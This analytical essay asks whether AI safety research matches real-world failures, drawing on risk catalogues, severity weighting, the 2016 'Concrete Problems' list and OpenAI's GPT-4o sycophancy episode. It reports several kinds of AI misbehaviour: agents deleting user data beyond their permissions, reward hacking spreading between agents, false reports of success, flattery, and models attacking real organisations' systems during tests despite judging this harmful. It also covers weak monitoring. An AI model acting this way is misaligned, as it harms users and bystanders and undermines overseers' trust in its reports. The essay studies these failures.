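*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) uses the same seven broad categories to compare the risks that developers describe, the risks that researchers describe and the harms that have occurred.

The risks reported by developers came from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Many models there have a model card, in which the developer explains what the model does and where it might fail. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 had a section about risks. On 52,983 of those, the developer had not replaced the template's request for details. Only 9,668 cards contained real information, but they mentioned risks 37,401 times, including repeats. For the risks identified by researchers, Rao and colleagues used a list of 967 that a project at MIT had compiled from 43 published frameworks. For harms,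 they used 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

The table below merges bias and toxic content with system failures, the two largest categories, because Rao and colleagues don't state in their text how researchers' 40% divides between the two.

| Category | Researchers' lists | Developers' cards | Incidents | Ratio, researchers | Ratio, developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content; system failures | 40% | 81% | 51% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
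| Malicious use | 17% | 4% | 22% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Misinformation | 6% | 10% | 13% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 3% | 8% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 18% | under 2% | 4% | 4.5 | under 0.5 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 7% | 0.6% | 2% | 3.5 | 0.3 |

For researchers, the differences from the incidents are 11, 5, 7, 4, 14 and 5 percentage points. They add up to 46, and half of that gives an index of 0.23. The same calculation for developers gives about 0.30.

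With all seven categories, the developers' index stays at 0.30 because developers mention both merged categories more often than they occur among the incidents (44% against 27% for bias and toxic content, and 37% against 24% for system failures). The researchers' index stays at 0.23 if bias and toxic content make up between 16% and 27% of their list. Outside that range it would be higher, up to 0.39 if the whole 40% falls under system failures.

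Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. For malicious use, this is convincing for developers, whose ratio is 0.2, but much less so for researchers, whose 17% isn't far below the incidents' 22%. Part of that difference may come from the labelling, because people sorted the researchers' list by hand and OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the hand-sorted list, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time, but it put 32 risks that people had placed elsewhere, about 3% of the list, under malicious use. The five-point gap could therefore shrink to two if the same labeller sorted both lists. Rao and colleagues reply that many of these disagreements weren't really errors, since the categories overlap. That's fair, but the overlap also makes the boundary between categories partly arbitrary,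 so a small gap partly depends on where the labeller draws that boundary.

A second coding of the incidents helps show how large a gap must be to be meaningful. The AI Incident Database publishes its own automated labels for 988 incidents under the same seven categories. Malicious use is the most common with 283 incidents, followed by system failures with 261 and bias and toxic content with 219. Rao and colleagues rank bias and toxic content first. The index between these two codings of much the same incidents is about 0.09. Using the database's labels instead of GPT-4o's would raise the researchers' index to at least 0.25 and the developers' to about 0.32, so the ranking of the two groups would not change.

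The choice of incident collection affects the result more. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news reports, 18% of incidents fall in a narrow category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, compared with about 6 of 988 (0.6%) in the AI Incident Database's labels. The index of difference between the two collections is therefore at least 0.17 on the narrow categories. An analyst who compared researchers' lists with *RiskNet* could easily conclude that researchers neglect cyberattacks.

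The developers' figures are also puzzling. Rao and colleagues say their comparison includes repeated mentions, but they report the same 44% and 37% for their catalogue of 2,863 unique risks. Repeats make up most of the 37,401 mentions, so removing them would be unlikely to leave both figures unchanged. If the comparison does include repeats, a popular card that other developers copy could count hundreds of times.

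The larger problem for anyone interested in alignment is that the 18% for social, economic and environmental harm measures how often such harms appear in risk lists, which indicates very little about how much research they receive. A framework can mention job losses in one line, and that line counts as much as a risk on which thousands of people work. People outside alignment research also write these frameworks, which cover subjects ranging from unequal access to technology to the environmental impact of data centres.

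The classification's narrow alignment category, for AI systems that act against human goals, accounts for less than 1% of both developers' risks and recorded harms. The category includes acting against users' goals, which describes the Replit deletion well, but software classified that case as a lack of capability or robustness. An index of 0.23 is therefore no evidence of whether alignment research matches deployment failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a review of the field, cites the study more carefully, as evidence of a gap between developers' assumptions and real-world impacts.

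### How the crosswalk decides the answer

To get closer to alignment, an analyst could compare failures in coding sessions with the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted. Inaccurate self-reporting appears in 22.6% of the failure episodes. None of Silva and Oduro's subfields has that name, but several could plausibly match it:

| Matching subfield | Papers | Share of safety papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
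| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| Monitoring | 18 | 0.8% | 0.04 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% | 0.2 |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% | 0.8 |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 779 | 35.7% | 1.6 |

Changing one row of the crosswalk changes the ratio by a factor of more than 50. The same papers and failures can therefore be used to argue either that researchers almost entirely ignore false reports or that false reports get more attention than they warrant.

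Someone could argue for either extreme. False reports of success have a deceptive effect, which is a reason to match them with "scheming and deception", but scheming usually means that a model conceals its aims. A model that claims too early to have finished may just be guessing carelessly, and Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in about half of these episodes. At the other extreme, interpretability might one day reveal when a model's report differs from what it has computed internally. Perhaps very few of the interpretability papers are about false reports, though, and Silva and Oduro also included general insights from toy models, which are small networks built for study.

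The broad match could still miss relevant work, because Silva and Oduro put research on the truthfulness of deployed models in a separate reliability class. The comparison also has the same problem of mixed conditions as in medicine, because the failures come only from coding agents while the papers cover all kinds of AI systems.

Reading a sample of the papers would be more informative than arguing about the match. Suppose an analyst reads 100 randomly chosen interpretability papers and finds three that test whether a model reports its own actions truthfully. The estimated total would then be about 23 papers, or 1% of safety research, instead of 761. This estimate would be rough, but it would count research on the failure itself.

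Published comparisons can hide the same choice. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) compared 319 incidents involving AI companies with 359 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Using real papers makes this closer to a proper test than a comparison with risk lists. More than half of the papers concerned attacks on the model itself, such as adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool it) and model extraction (copying a model by querying it). They report that model theft and adversarial examples account for less than 10% of the incidents. If these incidents are matched with the papers on model attacks, the ratio of research share to incident share is above 5.

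But when they compare the incidents with companies' rules for reporting security flaws, they match technical flaws, including model extraction, to two broader categories that hold 29% of the incidents. Matching the papers in the same way would bring the ratio closer to 2. They also say that the most common harms, toxic content and false information, make up 47% of incidents, but the two broad categories that contain them add up to only 41%.

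Piao and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is limited. Security conferences attract papers on technical attacks, which press-based incident records tend to miss, so the two sources would probably differ even if researchers as a whole had chosen their subjects perfectly.

### Weighting failures by severity

So far, every failure has counted equally, so that a programmer who loses a minute to a misunderstanding counts as much as one who loses a database. Severity weights correct this:

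weighted share = (number of failures of one kind × their weight) ÷ (the same product, added up over all kinds)

In Tang and colleagues' severity table, 8.51% of the coding episodes damaged a system, while 90.5% led only to lost effort or trust. Another 0.08% caused no damage of any kind, and the outcome of the remaining 0.91% couldn't be determined from the log.

If a damaging episode counts 20 times as much as any other, damage contributes 8.51 × 20 = 170 points for every 100 episodes and everything else contributes 91, so damage makes up 65% of the total. Using 9.5% instead of 8.51% would have given 68%, so "about two thirds" is right either way. The weight matters much more than this correction. Damage makes up 32% of the total with a weight of 5 and 90% with a weight of 100.

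One reasonable way to weight failures is by repair time. If an ordinary misunderstanding takes three minutes to fix and a broken build takes an hour, the broken build should count about 20 times as much. No single weight is correct for everyone, because a company whose customers depend on the system would reasonably choose a higher one than someone working on a hobby project.

Weighting can also change which failure looks most urgent. Faulty code appears in 18% of episodes, but a quarter of those involve damage, a much higher rate than average. If each episode with damage counts 20 times as much as an ordinary annoyance, episodes with faulty code rise to 39% of the total. A funder might then conclude that agents mainly need to become better programmers. The case for research on permission and obedience looks much stronger if damage that was hard to reverse gets a larger weight, because most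 of the 11 episodes with such damage involved an agent exceeding its permission. If each of these 11 episodes counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary annoyance, and easily reversed damage still counts 20 times as much, they make up about a fifth of the total, although this result rests on very few events.

The severity labels add more uncertainty. When Tang and colleagues repeated their analysis on 500 sessions with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, one of the main disagreements was over whether an episode caused lost effort or easily reversed damage. Giving damage 20 times the weight of lost effort magnifies every mistake in that distinction. If the true share of damaging episodes were 15%, they would make up 78% of the weighted total.

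Incident databases are harder to weight than session logs. Chen, Chhun and colleagues point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) that these databases can't measure risk, which combines likelihood with severity, without data on how much AI systems are used and how often incidents are reported. Multiplying each entry by its severity would rank only the harms that reached the news.

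### A checklist for published gap figures

1. **Shared categories.** Check that the analyst sorted research and failures under the same definitions, with somewhere to put items that don't fit. Rao and colleagues also tried a classification from Google DeepMind that has no category for system failures. Risks that didn't fit ended up under bias and toxic content, whose share of developers' risks rose from 44% to over 62%.
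2. **Independent coders.** Look for two people or two models that labelled the same items separately, and calculate the index between their results. A gap between research and failures should be well above that figure. It also helps if the same coders labelled both sides, because any leaning they have will then partly cancel out.
3. **Alternative crosswalks.** Ask for the narrowest and the broadest defensible match. If the ratio is below 1 with one and above 1 with the other, as it is for false reports by coding agents, the figure can't show whether researchers neglect the problem.
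4. **Severity weights.** Recalculate with at least a low, a middling and a high weight. Be wary if the ranking depends on a handful of severe cases, and find out who chose the weights, since users and developers bear different costs.
5. **Time lag.** Compare the dates on both sides. Older research and newer failures test whether researchers saw problems coming, while the reverse tests whether they responded. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35% of all recorded incidents but 57% of those from 2025. Against the 2025 incidents alone, the 17% in researchers' lists falls 40 points short, so the index must be at least 0.40, compared with 0.23 for the incidents that Rao and colleagues used. Some of that rise may reflect journalists' interest in deepfakes, but a gap figure based on incidents up to 2024 is already a poor description of the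 present.

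## Deciding whether a gap is a mistake

Even if a gap remains after every check, researchers may have chosen it deliberately and been right to do so. Whether it is a mistake depends on what they are doing instead and who else is working on the failures they don't study.

### The case for working ahead

The usual defence of a gap is that some failures appear only in more capable systems. Amodei, Olah and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which listed five problems that they expected to matter more as AI systems gained autonomy. A speech recogniser can do little harm by itself, but a system that runs an industrial process can do damage that nobody can correct in time. They also suggested that only a fairly sophisticated agent can cheat dangerously, which may explain why so few people had studied such cheating. Anthropic's *Risk Report*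 (2026) lists a related worry among the limits of its assessment: a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, the first failures will give little warning.

Solutions also take years to develop. If one takes eight years and the failure first occurs in five, researchers who start now will finish three years late, and those who wait for the failure will finish eight years late.

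Companies already have financial reasons to fix problems that annoy their customers, so public and charitable money may do more good on problems that customers aren't complaining about yet. Replit, for example, separated its databases after Lemkin complained, without waiting for a research programme. On this view, a well-run field should have a topic gap, because its researchers leave the profitable problems to companies.

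### The case against

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), named after a common measure of a model's performance, draws on studies of disasters such as the space shuttle Challenger explosion to argue that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand and that organisations failed to act. The paper rejects questions about risk from hypothetical future inventions, especially when they distract from how existing systems go wrong.

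Speculation also lacks feedback. An engineer who misunderstands a present failure finds out when the fix doesn't work, but a researcher who misunderstands a failure expected in 2035 may not find out until then. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, therefore want researchers to keep testing their ideas of what can go wrong against real cases. They differ from Amodei and colleagues more over how far ahead to look than over whether to look ahead. Amodei and colleagues had already conceded that talk of superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative and imprecise, and they preferred to describe risks as practical problems with existing methods.

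Kroll and colleagues complain about timing, but they also criticise alignment training, benchmarks and red-teaming for addressing the model but not the people, organisations and incentives around it. A researcher who studied only this year's coding agents could still fail by their standard. Anyone who cites them to support more alignment research on present failures is using only part of their argument.

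Another objection is that present failures may be early forms of later ones, which would make them the best way to study those later failures. Cawley (2026) quotes this argument in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, an article about safety tests of AI agents. Some evidence supports it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, showed that cheating carries over to other tasks, but not that it becomes more serious. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

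The economic argument is weakest for harms that could get a company sued, because a company that studies such a harm creates a record that plaintiffs' lawyers can use. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military aircraft was enough evidence, although the subsystem worked differently in the 737 MAX-8, and fatal accidents followed. AI companies do sometimes publish embarrassing findings. For example, Anthropic has described several incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computers. But outsiders can't tell what proportion of such findings a company publishes.

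### A simple model

One way to organise these arguments is to estimate what research on a failure is worth:

value = probability of the failure × harm if it happens × share of the harm that research could prevent × chance that nobody would otherwise solve it in time

Suppose a funder is choosing between two projects. One deals with coding agents ignoring instructions, a frequent but mild failure. The other deals with an AI system causing a national disaster, which is unlikely but severe. All the numbers here are invented and cover the next ten years.

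| Input | Frequent, mild failure | Rare, severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 100% | 2% |
| Harm | $10 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Share research could prevent | 50% | 10% |
| Chance it would otherwise go unsolved | 10% | 50% |
| Value of the research | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |

On the first three inputs alone, the mild failure ranks higher, at $5 billion to $2 billion. The last input reverses the ranking because the table uses only a 10% chance that companies won't deal with disobedient agents by themselves. If that chance is above 20%, the mild failure ranks higher again.

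So a funder who wants to leave present failures to companies should check whether companies are fixing them. The evidence on coding agents is mixed. Failures per message have fallen, but a growing share of those failures are cases where the agent didn't follow instructions.

The probability of the severe failure matters just as much and is far harder to check. Raising the estimate from 0.2% to 20% raises the estimated value of the research from $0.1 billion to $10 billion. Incident databases can't show which estimate is right, because the failure hasn't happened. Many disagreements about whether alignment research has the wrong priorities probably come from different estimates of this probability.

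The model also treats the two projects as unrelated. If present failures are early forms of later ones, work on the mild failure will also help with the severe one. Suppose it helps half as much as research aimed directly at the severe failure. It is then worth $0.5 billion for the mild failure plus $0.5 billion for the severe one, the same total as the other project. If the overlap is any larger, the funder should start with the mild failure in existing agents.

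Like disease burden, the result is only a starting point, because the formula leaves out cost and how many researchers already work on a problem. The number of researchers matters because the first ten may achieve more than the next hundred.

### How the 2016 list turned out

Amodei and colleagues chose five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. They illustrated all five with an imaginary cleaning robot. Ten years later, there is enough evidence to judge each problem.

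#### Negative side effects

A robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room and its objective doesn't mention vases. Deployed agents have plainly had similar failures. Replit's agent and the one at PocketOS destroyed data that their users needed. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, and its classifier labels 17.2% of them as destructive actions and 43.4% as overeagerness. The reports are unverified and self-selected, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often such failures occur, but the reports do show that they occur outside the laboratory.

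The match is imperfect because Amodei and colleagues expected problems from wishes the designer had failed to specify, whereas Lemkin had stated his repeatedly. The 2016 list has no name for an agent breaking an explicit instruction, which is the most common failure in the coding logs.

The practical remedy, separate databases, also differed from most of the proposed research. Amodei and colleagues discussed penalising an agent for changing its surroundings, which requires a definition of "change" that doesn't count a spinning fan. They also suggested penalising influence, so that a robot wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it didn't plan to use the water. Separate databases achieve something similar by removing the agent's means of causing harm.

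#### Reward hacking

The best prediction on the list was the robot that switches off its vision because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. According to Faisal, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked last, cheating in 62.8%.

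Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than the 2016 one because, as Faisal explains, it includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling the scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was using. Amodei and colleagues would probably have called that a side effect. The scores are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between the best and worst models is far too large to be noise.

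The test somewhat supports the view that companies fix such things themselves, since Claude Opus 5 had scored 14.1%. But a low score for an agent working alone may not hold for a team. In Vaid's experiments, which used 20,111 agents running on six leading models, agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The 2016 list did not cover cheating that spreads between agents.

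#### Scalable oversight

Some objectives take too much effort to check often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask everyone in the office about every object.

Anthropic has faced this problem on a much larger scale. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set containing the fourth incident, which happened in January but came to light only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. A person spending one minute on each would have needed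 about 77 working years to read them.

Amodei and colleagues were also right about this problem, and it remains open. People now routinely use AI systems to review other AI systems, but the missed incident shows that a search can look thorough and still leave out the files that matter.

#### Safe exploration

A robot that learns by trial and error should experiment with mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. The 2026 incidents partly fit this worry about unsafe experiments, because testing a system put outsiders at risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a security challenge 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software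 project. In its later account of the investigation, AISI (2026) reported that nobody was harmed.

But these agents were taking a test, whereas the 2016 paper was about agents that experiment in order to learn. The paper correctly predicted that developing AI could endanger bystanders, but these incidents are not evidence for the mechanism it described.

#### Distributional shift

A system may behave badly when its surroundings differ from those it was trained in, as when a robot trained in offices starts work in a factory. Anthropic's four incidents look like a clear example. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

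AISI's case is less clear. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and its researchers later replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Mistaking the real world for a test therefore can't be the whole explanation. The 2016 problem describes part of what went wrong, and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task seems to be another part.

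Newer models behaved better in the replays, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training and greater awareness of being tested. Either one could also explain a falling score on any other safety test, including Gray Swan's.

#### What the record is worth

Three of the five predictions look right and two look partly right, which is a good record for a paper written when few AI agents did useful work. But the record is less impressive than it sounds, because the headings are broad enough to fit many failures. The paper was also influential, so people now describe failures in its vocabulary, and nobody has scored a similar but forgotten list from 2016 for comparison.

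The predictions were also fairly cautious. Amodei and colleagues started from trends they could already see, such as the growth of reinforcement learning and autonomy. The success of these predictions supports looking ahead from existing methods, but it is weaker evidence for research on systems that nobody knows how to build.

Finally, researchers can predict a problem correctly without solving it, and ten years later none of the five problems has gone away. The record shows that researchers can estimate one quantity in the model, the probability of a failure, reasonably well. It provides much less evidence about another, the share of harm that research can prevent.

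### What Raji and Dobbe think the list missed

Raji and Dobbe took three of the five problems, found real failures that seemed to fit each one, and argued that the technical description missed the main cause.

For safe exploration they chose self-driving cars, which companies test and improve on public roads. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software hadn't identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and investigators put much of the blame on the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car's system failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden it but had come to rely on it too heavily. In both cases people failed to use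 an existing safety mechanism properly.

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the exposure of customers' private viewing records in the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix cancelled a later contest after a lawsuit. They doubt it would have done so without a law protecting video records, since weaker legal threats have done little about problems such as screen addiction. So while the threat of a lawsuit may discourage a company from studying a harm, it can also make the company stop causing it.

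For scalable oversight they chose IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and published studies. Its advice was often too general, and it couldn't adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers on evidence from very few cases. Doctors never became confident enough to use the tool on patients, and the project closed.

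Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers focus on what a developer controls, such as the reward and the training environment, and neglect engineering mistakes, users and people with little power over the system.

The 2016 list covers only accidents and explicitly supports separate work on privacy, security and fairness. That is a good defense of the list in the Netflix case, where no AI agent did anything unexpected, but not in the Uber case, because a test car killing a pedestrian is clearly an accident.

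A better reply is that the technical failure still mattered. If Uber's software had recognised the woman, the operator's phone would have made no difference. The crash needed both causes, so fixing either might have prevented it. It makes sense to focus on the one that people can fix more easily and reliably, which for cars in 2018 was probably supervision. An agent that works unattended for hours may have no operator supervising it, which makes the model's behaviour more important.

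Raji and Dobbe chose their four cases themselves. The cases can show that the list is incomplete, but not how often organisational failures are the main cause. Watson is also a strained example of scalable oversight, because its main problem was a lack of suitable data.

The incidents of 2026 support both sides. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both alignment problems in earlier reports on its models, yet people still ran the models with safeguards off in an environment that turned out to be connected to the internet. This closely resembles the pattern Kroll and colleagues find in older disasters. It is also evidence that alignment research had identified the right tendencies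 before they affected outsiders, and that identifying them wasn't enough.

### How much of today's safety comes from alignment

Even if AI systems rarely cause disasters now, alignment research may not be the reason, and its priorities may still be wrong. The most direct evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026.

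Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the evidence in the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

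Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A company with that power would be more likely to soften criticism than to add to it, so the review's critical findings are easier to trust than its reassuring one.

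Limited capability is a poor long-term safeguard because companies are working hard to make models more capable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* had already cited limited capability in 2025, when it reviewed the much weaker Claude Opus 4 models. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers a different danger, that AI could speed up its own development. It agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

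This strengthens the case for research on failures that haven't happened yet, because a low rate of serious harm doesn't show that anyone has solved the problem, and the time left to solve it may be short. A stronger case for such research doesn't mean that the current work is any good. If outside reviewers can't tell whether a model is misaligned, finding better ways to tell should be a high priority, and those methods need testing on real systems as well as imagined ones.

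### When a gap is a fault

A gap is a mistake only if the failure would persist without more research. The best evidence of this is a failure rate that stays level through several generations of models. Failures are also more likely to persist when they harm people who aren't the company's customers, or customers who never find out, because the company then has little commercial reason to fix them.

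For a gap to be a mistake, research must also be able to help with the problem. A low paper count may be fine for a problem like Lemkin's shared database, which needed an engineering fix.

A gap is a mistake only if the neglected research is worth more than the work it would replace. Research on failures that have not yet occurred is justified if its researchers can name the trend that will produce the failure and describe an observation in the next few years that would change their minds. The 2016 paper met the first requirement and proposed experiments that could help with the second. A project that meets neither has a weak case for funding that could go to studying failures people already face.

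Whether a gap is a mistake also depends on private work. If companies have large teams working on a problem but publish nothing, the fault is in what they disclose, and paying academics to repeat the work would be a waste.

Deepfakes and fraud meet the first condition, since their victims are mostly outsiders. But the AI system is usually doing what its user wants, so research on making it obey can't do much to prevent these harms. The remedies are safeguards against misuse and policing. A shortage of alignment papers on deepfakes therefore isn't a fault of alignment research in the narrow sense.

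False reports of success are a much stronger candidate. They are common, researchers can test for them, and companies hear little about the ones that users believe. Studying them would also help with more capable systems, whose overseers will depend even more on honest reports. But nobody has a reliable count of the existing research, so it is plausible but unproven that researchers have neglected them.

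## Checking whether relevant research is used

Counting papers doesn't measure whether the research is used. A failure with fifty papers about it looks well covered even if the companies that release AI products never use that research.

For research to protect anyone, people at those companies have to know about it, turn it into a test or a safeguard, and act on the results. An analyst can look for traces of this in several places:

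| Trace | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Release tests | A test for the failure whose result can stop a launch | Companies may keep tests private, or publish results that never affect a decision |
| Product documentation | Rules, safeguards and default settings that deal with the failure | A written rule may have no test behind it |
| Disclosure policies | Whether the company accepts outsiders' reports of the failure | A company may accept reports that its policy doesn't mention |
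| Interviews and surveys | Whether staff know the research, and what stops them using it | Samples are often small, and people want to look competent |

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, is a good test case because researchers had measured it years before it caused a public failure. Ethan Perez and colleagues measured it in 2022, mainly with artificial prompts in which the user first states a view. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on four more realistic tasks. In one, the assistant commented on an argument, a poem or a maths solution. Its comments were more positive if the user claimed to like the work and more negative if they claimed to dislike it. In another, the user challenged the assistant's answers by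 asking whether it was sure. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Sharma and colleagues released their tests for anyone to run.

They also looked for a cause in the data that developers use for training. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that people would prefer a response. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. People also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6%, but a developer that trains a model on what people like should still expect some flattery.

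Eighteen months later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update gave users' likes more influence over the model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw the problem clearly by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

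OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward for responses that got a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

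The second account also describes the checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions about topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no separate result |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
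| A/B test | Feedback and usage from a small group of users | Positive |

None of the release checks specifically measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance, but the release process didn't use that work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy.

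OpenAI then chose the good numbers over the testers' unease. The A/B test was a poor guide because it measured what people like. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well on such a test, and the failure will count as a success. Sharma and colleagues' results were a good reason to distrust the A/B test result.

It's less certain that their published tests would have caught the problems with the update. The task with poems and arguments comes close to testing for flattery, but none of the four tasks checks whether a model encourages someone's anger or a rash decision. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions running these tests on the withdrawn version. So the uptake gap may have been partly an evidence gap, because the available tests covered only some of the behavior users encountered.

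OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to let volunteers try some models before release, and to explain known limitations when it announces an update.

It has since done at least some of this. In the system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy". On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 model did nearly three times as well as the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The live figures are better evidence because the fixed messages may not resemble what people type, but OpenAI evaluated its own product in both cases.

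OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (October 2025) covers conversations with users in distress. More than 170 mental health experts helped with an update that, by OpenAI's measure, cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI also created a test set for emotional reliance as part of that launch. So research that was outside the release process in April had led to a published test within six months.

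These figures describe 2025 models that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI (2026) says the results in its GPT-5.5 system card come from offline tests unless noted otherwise. Offline tests were among the checks that missed the problem in April 2025. Readers also can't tell from a published score whether a worse one would have stopped the launch.

When OpenAI admitted that it had no "deployment evaluations" for sycophancy in GPT-4o, it was describing its checks before launch. It did monitor the update afterwards, which is how it came to act within days. The AI Disclosures Project took the admission to mean that nobody was monitoring the model after launch, and used the case to argue that companies neglect what happens after release. The Project also blames the failure on competition for market share, while the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom it quotes, sees an honest technical mistake. OpenAI's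 accounts don't settle which explanation is right, but on either one, another paper showing that models flatter people would probably have changed nothing.

### What companies let outsiders report

A disclosure policy tells independent researchers how to report a security flaw and which kinds of flaw the company will accept. Some companies also pay for reports. Besides comparing papers with incidents, Piao and colleagues collected the policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI-specific problems. Among developers of the underlying models, about half did. (The paper's own groups imply 53 companies rather than 48, since 46 acknowledge AI flaws and another 7 refuse reports of them, but that raises the share only to 20%.)

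Policies that mention AI problems treat them very differently:

| Problem | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
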